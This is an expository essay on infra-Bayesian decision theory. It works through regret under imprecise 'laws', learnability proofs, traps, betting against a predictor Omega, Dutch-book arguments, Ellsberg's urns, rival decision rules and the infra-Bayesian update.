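The regret of a policy under a law is the policy's worst-case expected loss minus the lowest worst-case expected loss that any policy achieves:

R(π, Λ) = E_Λ(π) − the minimum of E_Λ(π*) over all policies π*

With losses discounted and scaled as in the example of the bird and its levers, "always leave" has a worst-case loss of 0.5 under the stove law, and no policy does better. "Always touch" has a worst-case loss of 1.5, so its regret is 1. A policy that touches the stove in each of the first ten rounds and never again has a regret of 1 − γ¹⁰, which is 0.096 for γ = 0.99 and 0.010 for γ = 0.999. Ten burns therefore add little regret for a long-lived agent, whose γ is close to 1.

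Low regret under a law limits the agent's loss in the real world only if the law is true there. Suppose it is, and the agent's policy has a regret of 0.01. The agent's expected loss is then at most 0.51. If it rains every day, the rain accounts for 0.5 of this loss. Each touch of the stove adds a loss of at least 0.9, so the agent can spend at most slightly more than 1 per cent of its discounted time touching it. In dry weather, the agent can touch the stove more often and still keep its expected loss below 0.51.

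A more informative law gives a tighter bound. Suppose also that the chance of rain is never above 0.2. A law that includes this fact has a lowest worst-case loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The original stove law remains true and is a *coarsening* of the new one, meaning that it leaves out some of the new law's information. An agent with low regret under both laws gets the stronger guarantee without being told beforehand which law is more informative.

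Kosoy concedes that regret under a law sets a lower standard than regret in an environment. Suppose rain caused a loss of 2 instead of 0.5, and it rained exactly when the agent left the stove alone. An agent that always touched the stove would then lose at most 1 per round, and one that always left it alone would lose 2. The stove law allows this environment, but leaving the stove alone is still the best policy under the law, because the worst-case loss is 3 for touching and 2 for leaving. An agent that always leaves the stove alone therefore has zero regret under the law, even though it does far worse than it could in this environment. To exploit the link between stove and rain, an agent needs a law that includes it.

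### Finding out which law holds

An agent usually has several laws in its hypothesis class and does not know which are true. A class of laws is learnable in the same sense as a class of environments, except that regret under each law replaces regret in each environment.

Suppose the class contains the stove law and one rival, the charm law. Under the charm law, touching the stove never burns the agent, and the chance of rain after a touch is at most 0.2. If the agent leaves the stove alone, the law again puts no constraint on the rain. The worst-case loss is 0.1 for touching and 0.5 for leaving, so "always leave" has a regret of 0.4 if the charm law is true.

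The policy "touch the stove until it burns you, then never touch it again" learns both laws without needing to forecast the rain. If the charm law is true, the agent is never burned, keeps touching the stove, and has zero regret. If the stove law is true, the agent is burned exactly once, with probability one. Murphy does the most damage by causing the burn in the first round, where discounting shrinks it least. That burn adds 1 − γ to the total loss, so the regret is 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for an agent with γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as the horizon grows.

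This shortcut works because a single burn refutes the charm law. Often no single observation can refute a law, and Murphy may have reasons to hide what he can do. Even so, Matolcsi proves that classes of infra-bandits are learnable. In the proof, the agent tracks the average loss from each action and plays the one with the lowest average so far. It also tries the other actions in some rounds, which become rarer over time but never stop. If it explores on the square-numbered rounds, for example, exploration takes up 1 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent of the first million.

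Let a be the best action under the true law and c its worst-case expected loss. With a finite number of actions, the proof goes as follows.

1. In every round in which the agent plays a, the law prevents Murphy from raising the expected loss above c. The agent never stops trying a, so by the law of large numbers the average loss from a ends up at c or below, apart from a small error. This holds even though Murphy may change the distribution from round to round in response to what has happened.
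2. Outside the exploratory rounds, the agent plays whichever action has the lowest average. That average cannot be higher than the average for a, so it too is at most c plus a small error.
3. As soon as the average for some other action rises above this level, the agent drops the action. Its total loss is therefore at most about c per round, plus the cost of exploration, whose share of the total shrinks to nothing.
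4. The discounted loss is a weighted average of the agent's average losses up to each round, and as γ approaches 1 the weight moves to later and later rounds. So the discounted loss also ends up at c or below in the limit, and the regret tends to zero.

The argument still holds if Murphy doesn't choose the worst outcome in every round. Suppose a faulty thermostat makes the stove harder to predict, and touching it now burns with a probability anywhere between 0.1 and 1. The worst-case losses are still 1.5 for touching the stove and 0.5 for leaving it alone. For the first 1,000 rounds, Murphy might keep the chance of a burn at 0.1 and the sky clear whenever the agent touches the stove, and send rain whenever the agent leaves it alone. The average loss per round is then 0.1 for touching and 0.5 for leaving it alone, so the agent gets into the habit of touching. Murphy then makes the burn certain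 and sends rain in every round, so the agent loses 1.5 each time it touches the stove.

After about 400 of these rounds, the average loss from touching has risen to (1,000 × 0.1 + 400 × 1.5)/1,400 = 0.5, and the agent goes back to leaving the stove alone. It has lost about 700 over the 1,400 rounds, the same as if Murphy had made it rain constantly from the start and the agent had left the stove alone throughout. So Murphy gains nothing over constant rain, and with discounting he does worse, because the low-loss rounds came first and count for more.

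The agent in this proof never works out which law is true. If Murphy always burns it with probability 0.95, it cannot learn from experience whether the law allows any probability between 0.9 and 1 or only exactly 0.95. Kosoy and Pathak likewise observe that their own learner may never discover the full range of what its opponent is allowed to do. It does not need to, because options the opponent never uses do not hurt the learner. "Learning a law" therefore means coming to do about as well as an agent that knew the law, which is possible without ever believing that the law is true.

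The average-loss policy needs a limited number of actions and enough time to try each one repeatedly. How quickly an agent can learn is a separate question. A countable class of laws is learnable whenever every finite subset of it is, which helps with other kinds of law. The agent goes down the list of laws and, for each horizon, prepares only for as many as it has time to learn. As the horizon grows, it eventually prepares for every law on the list.

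### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Each try in that proof causes at most one bad round, but this isn't guaranteed in general. In Hutter's example, an agent that takes the wrong first step loses 1 in every later round, and it doesn't know whether left or right is wrong. Each environment is a law with one distribution for each policy, and regret under such a law is ordinary regret. The classical result therefore carries over unchanged, so a longer horizon doesn't help. Choices like this are called *traps*, and touching a stove that kills on contact would be one.

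Replacing the two laws with a single vaguer one doesn't help either. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is the law that admits both environments. If the agent can't randomize, either direction has a worst-case loss of 1. Every policy then has zero regret, so the class is formally learnable, but only because the law is so vague that no policy can guarantee a loss below 1.

Learning results for laws therefore need an assumption that rules out traps. Kosoy has pointed to a simple case, in which time divides into episodes and nothing carries over between them. For each law on a finite list, the agent can then treat following the best policy for that law until the episode ends as a single action, and use a standard bandit algorithm to choose among these actions. She has also proved that laws with a finite number of hidden states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with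 probability one, whatever Murphy does.

The real world doesn't meet these conditions, if only because agents in it can die or break. Matolcsi regards traps as a large open problem for both classical and infra-Bayesian learning, and one that infra-Bayesianism does not set out to solve. This seems fair, but it limits what the stove example can show. The agent can learn from burns because burns heal. The proof doesn't cover permanent harm, which a cautious person would most want to avoid without trying it first.

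### Why laws get probabilities

An agent that faces a trap, or just a short life, can still choose sensibly between policies that do well under different laws if it has a *prior over laws*, which gives each law an ordinary probability. The agent works out each policy's worst-case expected loss under each law, averages these losses using the prior, and chooses the policy with the lowest average. If its prior gives 90 per cent to the law under which going left is safe, it goes left, for an average loss of 0.1, though it learns nothing by doing so.

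Whether the agent should touch the stove to learn which law holds depends on its prior and on γ. Suppose it gives the charm law a probability of 1 per cent and the stove law 99 per cent. "Always leave" has zero regret under the stove law and 0.4 under the charm law, so its average regret is 0.004. "Touch until burnt" has a regret of 1 − γ under the stove law and zero under the charm law. For γ = 0.99 its average regret is 0.0099, so the agent does better by never touching the stove. For γ = 0.999 its average regret is only 0.00099, so finding out is worth one burn.

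Classically, if a class is learnable, Bayes-optimal policies learn it. This also holds for laws, under the same conditions. Regret is never negative, so one law's regret times its prior probability cannot exceed the average regret over all the laws. If the average is 0.0001, the regret under a law with a probability of 1 per cent is at most 0.01. As the average goes to zero, so does the regret under each law, though the bound is looser for laws the agent considered unlikely.

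In the comments on Gelb's series, two readers found it odd that the agent averages over laws, takes the worst case within each law, and then averages again within each distribution that the law allows. One of them asked Kosoy what could justify giving probabilities to the laws themselves. Having a law at all, the reader argued, means admitting that the truth is not among one's complete hypotheses and that one cannot put probabilities on what the law leaves open.

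She replied in part that the truth lies outside the class, but that the class probably contains some informative law that is a coarsening of the truth. She described how a prior over laws might arise from a Bayesian prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours the simple ones. That Bayesian prior is far too demanding to compute with, so each description is replaced by a law that is true of it and that the agent can handle, and the law takes on the description's probability. Within each law, the agent leaves open the details it had to drop.

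She also justified the prior without appealing to belief. A complicated law usually takes longer to learn than a simple one, so it is unreasonable to demand equally low regret under both. A prior that gives complicated laws less weight allows more regret under them. The prior is optional, and Kosoy said that her own papers work only with bounds that hold for every law in a class at once. An agent could also have Knightian uncertainty about the laws themselves, with a credal set of priors instead of a single one. Averaging over laws and preparing for the worst law are the two extremes of this approach.

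An average over laws is also equivalent to a single law. It is as if one of the laws were drawn at random according to the prior, without the agent knowing which, and Murphy then chose the worst case within it. In the first round, an agent with the 99 and 1 per cent prior thinks that touching the stove burns with a probability between 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and 0.99. This range defines a credal set, and its worst case equals the average of the two laws' worst cases, weighted by the prior.

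On Kosoy's account of where the prior comes from, the number a prior gives a law is the total probability of the complete descriptions that the agent replaced with that law, not the probability that the law is true. For example, suppose a better-informed law includes the stove law and also limits the chance of rain to 0.2. The stove law is true whenever the better-informed law is, so it can't be less likely to be true. A prior may still give 0.1 to the stove law and 0.3 to the better-informed one. The 0.3 comes from the descriptions that the agent replaced with the better-informed law, and the 0.1 from those for which it could manage only the stove law.

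## Bets offered by someone who predicts the bettor

Other people and some programs can predict what an agent will do and act on the prediction before the agent acts. Kosoy told AXRP that this is a special case of the nonrealizable problem. An agent cannot perfectly predict something that predicts it, because it would then need a perfect model of itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses this difficulty to construct a betting game that a Bayesian loses. Gelb calls the result a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to the bettor but together guarantee a loss.

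### Two questions and a predictor

Two yes-no questions, A and B, have four possible pairs of answers, all equally likely. A predictor called Omega picks one of the questions to ask a player, who may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega can foresee the true answers and how the player would respond to each question.

Bob, a Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question. He assumes that his answer doesn't affect the truth, which Gelb calls a normal causality assumption. If he thinks Omega picks at random, he expects to be right half the time. A bet is then worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to him, so he accepts.

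Suppose Bob would answer yes to either question. Omega looks for a question that he would get wrong:

| True answers to A and B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | either | +1.10 |
| yes, no | B | −1 |
| no, yes | A | −1 |
| no, no | either | −1 |

Bob wins only if he would have been right about both questions, which has probability 1/4. His expected result is 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 a round, whatever answers he plans to give. Omega has to know both the true answers and Bob's answers, because with only one of these it could not tell which question he would get wrong. Bob does worse as the list of questions grows, and with ten to choose from, he would win about one round in a thousand.

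Bob wins one round in four, so he is not guaranteed to lose money in a single round. Over 100 rounds, though, he can expect to lose 47.50, and he has almost no chance of making a profit.

### Leaving Omega's choice open

Gelb's other player, Ingrid, is an infra-Bayesian. She agrees with Bob about the questions, but her law doesn't constrain how Omega chooses between them. Her credal set therefore contains every distribution that gives each pair of true answers a probability of 1/4. These include one in which Omega picks at random and one in which Omega picks as in the table above, which is the worst case for a player who always says yes. For every other plan to bet, the set contains a distribution that is just as bad.

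| Ingrid's plan | Worst-case expected winnings | Best-case expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on either question | −0.475 | +0.575 |
| Bet on one question, refuse the other | −0.50 | +0.55 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

The middle plan, betting only on A, has the lowest worst-case payoff. Omega can ask A whenever Ingrid would be wrong and B whenever she would be right, so she never wins. She therefore refuses to bet on either question.

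Ingrid's policy matters because Murphy picks the distribution based on it. Within each distribution in her set, neither the true answers nor Omega's choice depends on what she says, so she does not have to believe that Omega is hostile or that her answer changes the truth.

Her caution costs her 0.05 a round if Omega picks at random, and more if Omega is friendly. She could recover most of this over many rounds if her hypothesis class also included the law "Omega picks at random", since she could then try some bets and stop if they went badly. The game also suits the worst-case rule unusually well because it is zero-sum, with Omega gaining whatever the player loses. Kosoy remarked on AXRP that infra-Bayesian agents trivially do as well as possible in zero-sum games because they already imagine that they are playing one.

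### What a Bayesian can reply

Bob might suspect that Omega expected him to say yes and therefore chose a question whose true answer is no. If he now gives "no" a probability of 75 per cent, he bets on no and expects to win 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.575. But if Omega foresaw this switch too, the true answer is probably yes. Suspicion alone can't make Bob refuse to bet, because once he hears the question, his probabilities for yes and no add up to one. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, and a bet on that side seems to him to be worth at least 0.05.

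*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) analyses a very similar case. A seller offers two boxes for 1 dollar each, and the buyer may take at most one. The day before, she put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box he buys contains money with probability 1/4, so he loses 0.25 dollars on average. The buyer knows all this, but he also knows that at least one box contains money, so he gives at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. He values that box at 1.50 dollars or more and buys it.

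Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, and not against precise probabilities. Under evidential decision theory, which also treats the act as evidence about the prediction, the buyer keeps his money. Bob could reason the same way. Whether he says yes or no, Omega will have foreseen it, so he has only a 1/4 chance of being right. Each bet is then worth −0.475 to him, and he refuses both, using a single probability distribution rather than a credal set.

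So the game defeats only a Bayesian who keeps the causality assumption. Gelb concludes that Bob must either give up that assumption or lose money, and that giving it up commits him to an odd causal structure. Although exactly one of yes and no is true, Bob has to act as if whichever answer he gives is false three times out of four.

Bob might avoid this oddity with an accurate model of Omega. Leike and colleagues cite a result about infinitely repeated games. If every player gives the other players' actual policies positive probability and acts Bayes-optimally, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own policy. However, Bob would need Omega's policy among his hypotheses, and that policy depends on a model of Bob. Leike and colleagues construct a class of policies for such players, but it relies on a reflective oracle, which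 no computer can run.

Bob could also simply notice that he keeps losing. Suppose he applies Laplace's rule to his own record and bets whenever the next bet looks profitable. After w wins and l losses, the rule gives him a chance of (w + 1)/(w + l + 2) of winning the next bet. A bet is profitable if this chance is above 10/21, or about 48 per cent, which works out as

l < 1.1w + 0.1

His net winnings so far are 1.1w − l, so he bets only while he has not lost money overall. His net loss therefore never exceeds 1 dollar, whatever Omega does.

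This is a good defence, but it too gives up the causality assumption, because Bob now assigns yes and no the same chance of winning even when that chance is far below one half. It can also make him quit too early. If Omega picks at random, Bob has an even chance of losing the first bet, and if he loses it he never bets again and forgoes 0.05 in every later round. A more patient Bayesian would risk further losses to keep testing, as would an infra-Bayesian who did not know which law held.

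Learning from losses is harder for a common kind of program that estimates the average payoff of each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. Suppose Omega foresees the program's usual choices but not its random trials. While the program is usually refusing, its occasional trial bets earn 0.05 on average because Omega can't foresee which side they will take. The program's estimate for betting then rises above its estimate for refusing, so it goes back to betting, and Omega can exploit it again.

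Refusing is not *ratifiable* here, because another action looks better once Omega expects a refusal. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner of this kind can't converge to a policy that is not ratifiable, so it can't converge to refusing. A ratifiable policy always exists in that paper's setting, but in some cases the learner normally can't converge to it either, and so never settles on a policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate whole policies, as Ingrid does, and not only the values of single actions.

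Bob and Ingrid start with the same true beliefs about the questions. Bob also assigns probabilities to Omega's choice, which lead him to bet and lose. Ingrid does better in this game by assigning none, and she loses nothing. A Bayesian can do about as well as Ingrid, but only by giving up a true causal assumption that she can keep.

### A coin that Omega cannot foresee

Ingrid's refusal makes sense only if Omega can foresee her answer. If she hears the question and then tosses a fair coin that Omega could not have predicted, she is right half the time on either question and expects to win 0.05. If her law includes the fact that Omega cannot foresee the toss, her worst-case expected winnings from tossing are also 0.05, so she prefers tossing to refusing.

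Bob has no such reason to toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers to randomise, and may do so only when two options are tied. If Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely, he may toss a coin, but he may also say yes every time. If he thinks yes is 51 per cent likely, he strictly prefers yes, and Omega can predict him again.

Infra-Bayesianism uses deterministic policies because whether Omega can foresee the toss is a fact about the world. A policy that assigns probabilities to actions implicitly assumes that the agent has a source of randomness which nothing in the environment can predict or influence. Treating the toss as another action, whose result the agent observes, removes this assumption, and the law then describes the coin.

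The description matters in Omega's game. If Omega foresees the toss in a fraction s of the rounds, the player's expected winnings are

0.05 × (1 − s) − 0.475 × s = 0.05 − 0.525s

which is positive only if s is below 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent. Under a law that limits s to 5 per cent, tossing the coin is worth at least 0.024 a round. If the limit is 20 per cent, the worst case is −0.055, and refusing is better.

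In practice, a program's random choices may be predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a seller who knows a deterministic program's source code can predict its behaviour perfectly, which would include any pseudorandom numbers it generates from a known starting value. People are predictable too, and they mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020, winning 61 per cent more often than it lost.

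An opponent can also punish a bettor for randomising. In one version of the box game, the seller empties both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin, even though she can't predict how it will land. A theory can represent this directly if it treats the toss as an action in the environment.

### The Dutch-book argument for precise probabilities

Philosophers more often use Dutch books to argue for precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey. Suppose someone will buy or sell either of two tickets for 0.40 each, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker buys both for 0.80 and collects 1 whatever the weather, so the seller is certain to lose 0.20. In general, if a person's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side.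 In 1955, Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey those laws.

Bob's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and his losses to Omega don't contradict the converse theorem. In a classic Dutch book, the victim loses however the facts turn out, so a bookmaker who knows only the victim's prices can construct it. Omega has to know the facts and pick the question to match. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer a similar objection to their own example by having a separate predictor fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer about what is in them. A third party could likewise choose Omega's question, but Bob's loss would still depend on someone's foresight, so it would not expose an inconsistency in his probabilities the way the rain tickets expose one in their seller's.

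The standard argument has little force against Ingrid, because it assumes that for every ticket there is one price at which she would either buy or sell. One example is a ticket that pays 1 on heads for the coin whose chance of heads is between 0 and 1/4. An infra-Bayesian who considers this ticket alone will pay nothing for it and will not sell it for less than 0.25. She will neither buy nor sell at prices in between. A bookmaker cannot combine the bets she accepts into a sure loss. Each bet has expected winnings of at least zero under every distribution in her credal set, so their total does too, whereas a sure loss would have negative expected winnings.

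The argument also needs an agent that cannot refuse to bet, since anyone can prevent a sure loss by refusing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If Omega could force Ingrid to answer, and she had no hidden coin, her worst case would be −0.475 a round, the same as Bob's result. The argument also assumes that the values of separate bets add up. A person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but not both. The encyclopedia calls a basic version of the argument "far from cogent", though it accepts that, under idealised conditions, prices that break the laws of probability reveal a defect in how a person evaluates bets. That is a reason for whatever betting prices a person has to obey the laws of probability, but not a reason to have a single price for everything.

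Having two prices can also be costly. Suppose someone offers the infra-Bayesian a ticket on heads for 0.10 and, later, a ticket on tails for 0.80. The first ticket's worst-case expected gain is −0.10, because heads may be impossible. The second's is −0.05, because tails may have a probability of only 0.75. Together the tickets cost 0.90 and are certain to pay 1. An agent that knows both offers are coming and compares whole policies buys both. An agent that judges each ticket separately as it arrives buys neither and misses a sure gain of 0.10.

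## Ellsberg's urns: choosing and updating without a probability

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a player bets on its colour. In the version on EconPort, an online teaching resource for economics, a correct bet pays $100 and a wrong one nothing. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. The same people commonly prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow.

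No probabilities R, B and Y for red, black and yellow can explain both choices. Preferring red to black implies R > B, but preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies B + Y > R + Y, and so B > R. Risk aversion doesn't help explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

The choices break Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Yellow pays nothing under either of the first two bets and $100 under either of the others, so by this principle it should not affect whether the player prefers red or black. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) answered that many reasonable people neither wish nor tend to follow Savage's principles here, and that their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly".

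The worst-case rule produces both choices. Let a winning bet pay 1, and let p be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − p.

| Bet pays on | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A player who compares bets by their lowest expected payoff picks red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. A player who considers only values of p from 0.3 to 0.4, instead of the full range, makes the same choices, so we can infer only that the player's range extends to both sides of 1/3.

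### The axioms behind the worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which patterns of choice amount to following the worst-case rule. In their setting, an option gives a result for each possible state of the world (here, each colour), and the result may itself be a lottery with known odds. In plain words, their axioms are:

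- The agent can compare any two options, and its preferences do not run in a circle.
- A small enough change in the odds of a lottery never reverses a strict preference.
- An option whose result is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Suppose the agent prefers one option to another, and a coin toss may replace whichever it chose with a fixed payoff. Its preference stays the same.
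- If the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either.
- The agent is not indifferent between everything.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some credal set. Its choices determine the set.

The coin-toss axiom with the fixed payoff weakens the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, which allows any replacement, not just a fixed payoff. With Ellsberg's urn, other replacements can change which bet the player prefers. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a bet on yellow replaces the player's chosen bet. The bet on black becomes worth half of p plus half of 2/3 − p, which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The bet on red becomes worth as little as 1/6, if there are no yellow balls. The player now prefers black, because the chance of yellow rises as the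 chance of black falls. A fixed payoff can't offset uncertainty about the urn, so it doesn't change the ranking.

The axiom about indifference expresses the aversion to unknown odds. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case chance of winning of 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mixture of balls.

The theorem derives the set from the agent's choices, so the set need not match what the agent knows about the urn. A person who knows only that p is at most 2/3 may still choose as if p lay between 0.3 and 0.4. Infra-Bayesianism instead starts from a law and derives the agent's choices from it.

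### Rival rules

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed another rule in 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, he wanted a rule for situations in which evidence is extremely sparse. His rule weighs the worst case against the best:

value = t × lowest expected payoff + (1 − t) × highest expected payoff

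With t = 1 this is the worst-case rule. With t = 0.4, black is worth 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, more than the 1/3 for red, and red or yellow is worth about 0.73, more than the 0.67 for black or yellow. This reverses both of Ellsberg's choices. Such a player also violates the axiom about indifference, since black and yellow are worth 0.4 each but a coin toss between them is worth only 1/3. Any t above 1/2 gives the common choices.

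Minimax regret compares each bet with the best available one for every possible value of p, and picks the bet whose largest shortfall is smallest. Red and black tie because each has a largest shortfall of 1/3, red when p is 2/3 and black when p is 0. The other pair also ties, so this rule doesn't explain why people prefer one bet to the other in each pair. It also makes the ranking of two bets depend on which other bets are available. If the player may bet on yellow as well, black can fall short by 2/3, because yellow wins with that probability when there are no black balls. Red still falls short by at most 1/3, so it now ranks above black.

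*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the worst-case rule with several rules that can leave more than one option open. Under *maximality*, an agent rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Red is better than black for small p and worse for large p, so the agent may take either. Maximality therefore allows Ellsberg's choices but doesn't predict them, and it drops the axiom that any two options can be compared.

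Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. He objected that maximality lets an agent choose an option that is best under no distribution, and that the worst-case rule can require it. Suppose the player can bet on black, bet on yellow, or take a sure 0.3. Whatever the urn contains, at least one of the two colors has a probability of 1/3 or more, so betting on that color is better than taking 0.3. The worst-case rule still selects the 0.3, because each bet's worst-case expected payoff is 0.

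This objection holds only if the player can't randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between black and yellow is worth 1/3 under every distribution, so a worst-case player with a coin declines the 0.3. More generally, if an agent can randomise freely among its options and nothing in the world can predict the outcome, then its worst-case choice is also a best choice under some distribution in the set. But an agent may not have a coin whose tosses are unpredictable, as the game with Omega showed.

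### Can the worst-case rule imitate the others?

Kosoy has argued that the choice between these rules matters less than it seems, because the worst-case rule can reproduce the choices of Hurwicz's rule if it starts from a different credal set. To construct that set, she takes the option a that Hurwicz's rule selects and finds the distribution μ in the original set under which a does best. She then mixes each distribution in the original set with μ, giving weight t to that distribution and 1 − t to μ.

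Under the new set, the worst case of any option is t times its old worst case plus 1 − t times its expected payoff under μ. This sum can't exceed the option's Hurwicz value, because the expected payoff under μ can't exceed the option's best case. For a, the sum equals the Hurwicz value. Since a is optimal by Hurwicz's rule, it also has the highest worst case under the new set, and any option that ties with it there is optimal by Hurwicz's rule too.

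The argument is correct, and it works for the choice between red and black. With t = 0.4, the player picks black, which does best when p = 2/3. Mixing each distribution in the set with the one where p = 2/3, giving the latter 60 per cent of the weight, raises the lowest p from 0 to 0.4. Black's worst case is then 0.4, compared with 1/3 for red, so the worst-case rule also picks black.

But the same set gives the wrong answer for the other pair. With p between 0.4 and 2/3, red or yellow has a worst case of 1/3, so the worst-case rule picks black or yellow, while Hurwicz's rule picks red or yellow. Constructing the set from that pair instead gives a different set, in which yellow has a probability of at least 0.4. No single set that respects the 30 red balls can make the worst-case rule agree with Hurwicz's on both pairs. Black and yellow would each need a probability above 1/3 under every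 distribution in the set, but their probabilities add up to only 2/3.

So the reduction works one decision problem at a time, and the set it produces no longer describes only what the agent knows about the urn. The reduction also weakens the guarantee that was the main argument for using the worst case, because the new set for red and black excludes an urn with no black balls, even though the real urn may have none.

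An agent that has one fixed loss function and chooses one policy for its whole life faces only one decision problem, so the reduction does apply to it. Kosoy adds a qualification: if the agent's prior favours simple hypotheses, the altered prior will too, provided the loss function is simple and t is not too small. A complicated loss function would bias the altered prior toward hypotheses tailored to it.

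She has also asked which decision rules keep natural classes of laws learnable. Hurwicz's rule does for every t, so learnability alone doesn't single out the worst-case rule. Some rules that seem harmless don't, such as one that adds together an agent's separately calculated worst cases for two different payoffs. Whether any other interesting rules do is an open problem. On present evidence, the better argument for the worst-case rule is still the guarantee it provides.

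### A plan that the agent abandons

An agent that chooses a complete policy at the start never has to revise its beliefs, because it can look up what the policy prescribes for the history it has seen. But planning for every possible history is seldom feasible, so an agent needs a way to reconsider midway without working against its original aims. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, whatever it observes, it still wants to follow the plan that was best in advance. A Bayesian agent that updates by Bayes's rule is dynamically consistent.

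Credal sets make this harder. Suppose yellow pays 1, and the agent may choose whether red or black also pays 1. It chooses after hearing whether the ball is yellow, but it can plan beforehand. At the planning stage, choosing black amounts to a bet on black or yellow, with an expected payoff of 2/3, while choosing red amounts to a bet on red or yellow, whose expected payoff is 1/3 in the worst case. The agent therefore plans to choose black.

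It then hears that the ball is not yellow. The obvious update applies Bayes's rule to each distribution in the set separately. The probability of black becomes p/(p + 1/3), which runs from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red runs from 1/3 to 1. Each in its own worst case, black is now worth 0 and red is worth 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

The agent knew that it might hear "not yellow", and its choice makes no difference if the ball is yellow. Yet it ends up following a policy that it had valued at 1/3 instead of one that it had valued at 2/3. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have paid up to 1/3 to prevent it.

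The trouble arises because Murphy can choose a different urn after the update. Beforehand, an urn with no black balls is a poor choice for him, since it holds 60 yellow balls and yellow pays the agent. Once the agent learns "not yellow", the separate update no longer counts those winnings, and that urn becomes the worst case for the agent's plan.

### Carrying the yellow branch forward

The infra-Bayesian update keeps those winnings on the books. It replaces each probability distribution with an *a-measure*, written (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor, and b a constant offset. If f is the payoff in each outcome, the a-measure gives it the value

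λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions. The agent ranks options by their lowest value over the set.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives the update in a form suited to finite problems. Let L be 1 for the outcomes that remain possible and 0 for those that the observation has ruled out, and let g be the payoff in the outcomes that are ruled out. Then

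(λμ, b) becomes (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here λμL keeps the probability of the remaining outcomes without rescaling it to one, and the added term is the expected payoff from the outcomes that have been ruled out.

For the urn, "not yellow" leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and p on black. The yellow branch had probability 2/3 − p and paid 1, so b becomes 2/3 − p. Three of the possible urns show what happens:

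| p | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset b | Value if black pays | Value if red pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Black is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3 whatever the urn holds, and red is worth 1 − p, or 1/3 in the worst case. These values are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan.

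One step remains, which is to rescale the whole set so that a payoff of 0 in every remaining outcome has value 0 and a payoff of 1 in every remaining outcome has value 1. Write V for the lowest value over the set before the update, and [f, g] for the option that pays f in the remaining outcomes and g in the others. The complete rule is

new value of f = (V[f, g] − V[0, g]) / (V[1, g] − V[0, g])

In the example, V[0, g] is the worst case of a bet on yellow alone, which is 0, and V[1, g] is 1, so the rescaling changes nothing and black stays at 2/3. Rescaling generally changes the values but keeps the options in the same order, because it subtracts the same amount from every option's value and divides by the same positive amount.

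If the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes's rule. The payoff from the ruled-out branches is then the same constant in all three terms and cancels, leaving the expected payoff on the remaining outcomes divided by their probability. With several distributions the payoff doesn't cancel, because Murphy may pick a different distribution for each term.

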